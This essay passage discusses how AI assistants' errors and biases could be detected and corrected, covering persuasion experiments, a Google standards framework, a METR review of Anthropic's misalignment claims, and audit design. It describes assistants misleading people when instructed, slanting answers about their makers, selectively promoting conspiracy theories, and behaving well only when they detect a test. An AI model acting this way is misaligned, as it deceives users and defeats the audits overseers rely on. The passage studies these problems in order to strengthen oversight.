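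There is less evidence that an assistant would hide a problem on purpose. The conspiracy experiments show that several models can mislead people when researchers tell them to, but not that any assistant on the market has such an aim of its own. To hide a problem, an assistant would also have to mislead people consistently across millions of conversations, and anyone can ask it the same question twice and publish the answers.

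One person can discover a flaw, but correcting it usually takes many more. Suppose a journalist proves that an assistant gives slanted answers about its own maker. Readers who ask the assistant whether the report is true may hear that the evidence is disputed. If enough of them accept this, the company faces little pressure to fix the problem. The argument is strongest when people who hear about a problem use the suspect system to judge the report.

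Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, take this worry further, arguing that people cannot simply control AI from outside because it already shapes the attention and reasoning they would use to control it. They want humans and AI to check each other, with AI required to justify its claims, show uncertainty and offer varied sources. Their paper presents no experiment. If they are right about AI's influence, people who reached their views without an assistant become especially valuable for checking it.

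Competition among assistants offers some protection when a fault is limited to one company, because rivals have no reason to repeat it and may gain from exposing it. Competition helps less with faults that many models share, such as false claims they all learned from the same text.

Evidence from outside AI systems can break the circle completely, as long as people see it and give it weight. Court records, measurements and interviews do not change when an assistant misdescribes them. In the video experiment, the deceiving assistant mostly failed to mislead people who watched the clip. But interviews cost money, and assistants can reduce the income that pays for them. An assistant can also send people to fewer sources without saying anything false.

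Assistants might instead make people better judges. The conspiracy experiments give some reason for hope, because the conversations worked by offering evidence that many people responded to. But a person can correct one false belief without getting better at spotting the next. To test whether judgement improves, researchers could let people practise with an assistant for several months, then take it away and ask them to judge new claims with known answers. If users did better than a comparison group, the assistant would have improved their judgement, whereas if they did worse, they had probably been relying on it.

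### What a trustworthy assistant would need

Marchal and colleagues at Google propose standards for "epistemic AI agents", systems that pursue knowledge without constant human input and change what people know. These could include AI journalists, teachers and scientists. They also describe AI archivists that reorganise stored knowledge and so affect what people can still find. This matters for correcting errors, because an old newspaper is a good check on an assistant only if the assistant does not control the archive.

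Under the framework, a system should have three properties that outsiders could verify. Competence means that the system does its job reliably. This is the easiest property to test, at least on questions with known answers. Falsifiability would mean that other people can show when a claim is wrong. This is much easier with an answer that gives a precise source than with a fluent summary that doesn't. Epistemic virtue means good habits in handling knowledge, presumably including admitting doubt and not hiding inconvenient evidence.

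An assistant can have one of these properties without the others. One that gets 95% of its answers right but never shows its sources is competent but hard to correct. One that cites everything may still present only the facts that favour one side, as GPT-4o did when it used accurate claims to promote conspiracy theories. Testing for virtue would therefore require checking what an answer leaves out, and judges will often disagree about that.

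Marchal and colleagues also want technical systems that record where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience. A school that teaches students to assess evidence without AI might serve this purpose, as might an archive that accepts no generated text. Such places would lower ρ in the formula by preserving people and records whose errors are less likely to match those of the assistants. A sanctuary could be valuable even if its members were somewhat less accurate than an assistant, because they could catch mistakes that a checker prone to the same mistakes would miss.

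The authors work for a company that sells AI assistants. Their standards could still be right, but the company would have a conflict of interest if it also judged its own product by them.

### Whether outsiders can check

Outsiders can test an assistant's answers to ordinary questions, but they cannot see internal test results or how the company monitors its systems unless the company lets them.

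A recent review shows both the value of such access and its limits. On 20 October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published its review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

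METR also saw examples that were left out of the public version of the report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, and an assistant's summary of that version would have given the same impression.

The review covered catastrophic risks and did not test whether Claude gives people accurate information about the news. Its main reason for reassurance may also weaken over time. If a model is safe largely because it cannot do much harm, each more capable model needs a new assessment, and safety depends more on the safeguards.

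Tests are becoming harder to interpret because models increasingly detect signs that they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects such signs could pass every audit.

Checks on factual answers are less exposed to this problem. A question about a tax rule looks the same whether it comes from an auditor or a taxpayer, so a model has little basis for telling them apart. Auditors could make their questions even harder to detect by reusing real users' questions, with permission, and spreading them over many accounts. A random sample of past conversations would avoid the problem, since the model gave those answers before they were chosen for review. Auditors would still need to judge the answers against evidence that did not come from the model or from other models likely to share its mistakes.
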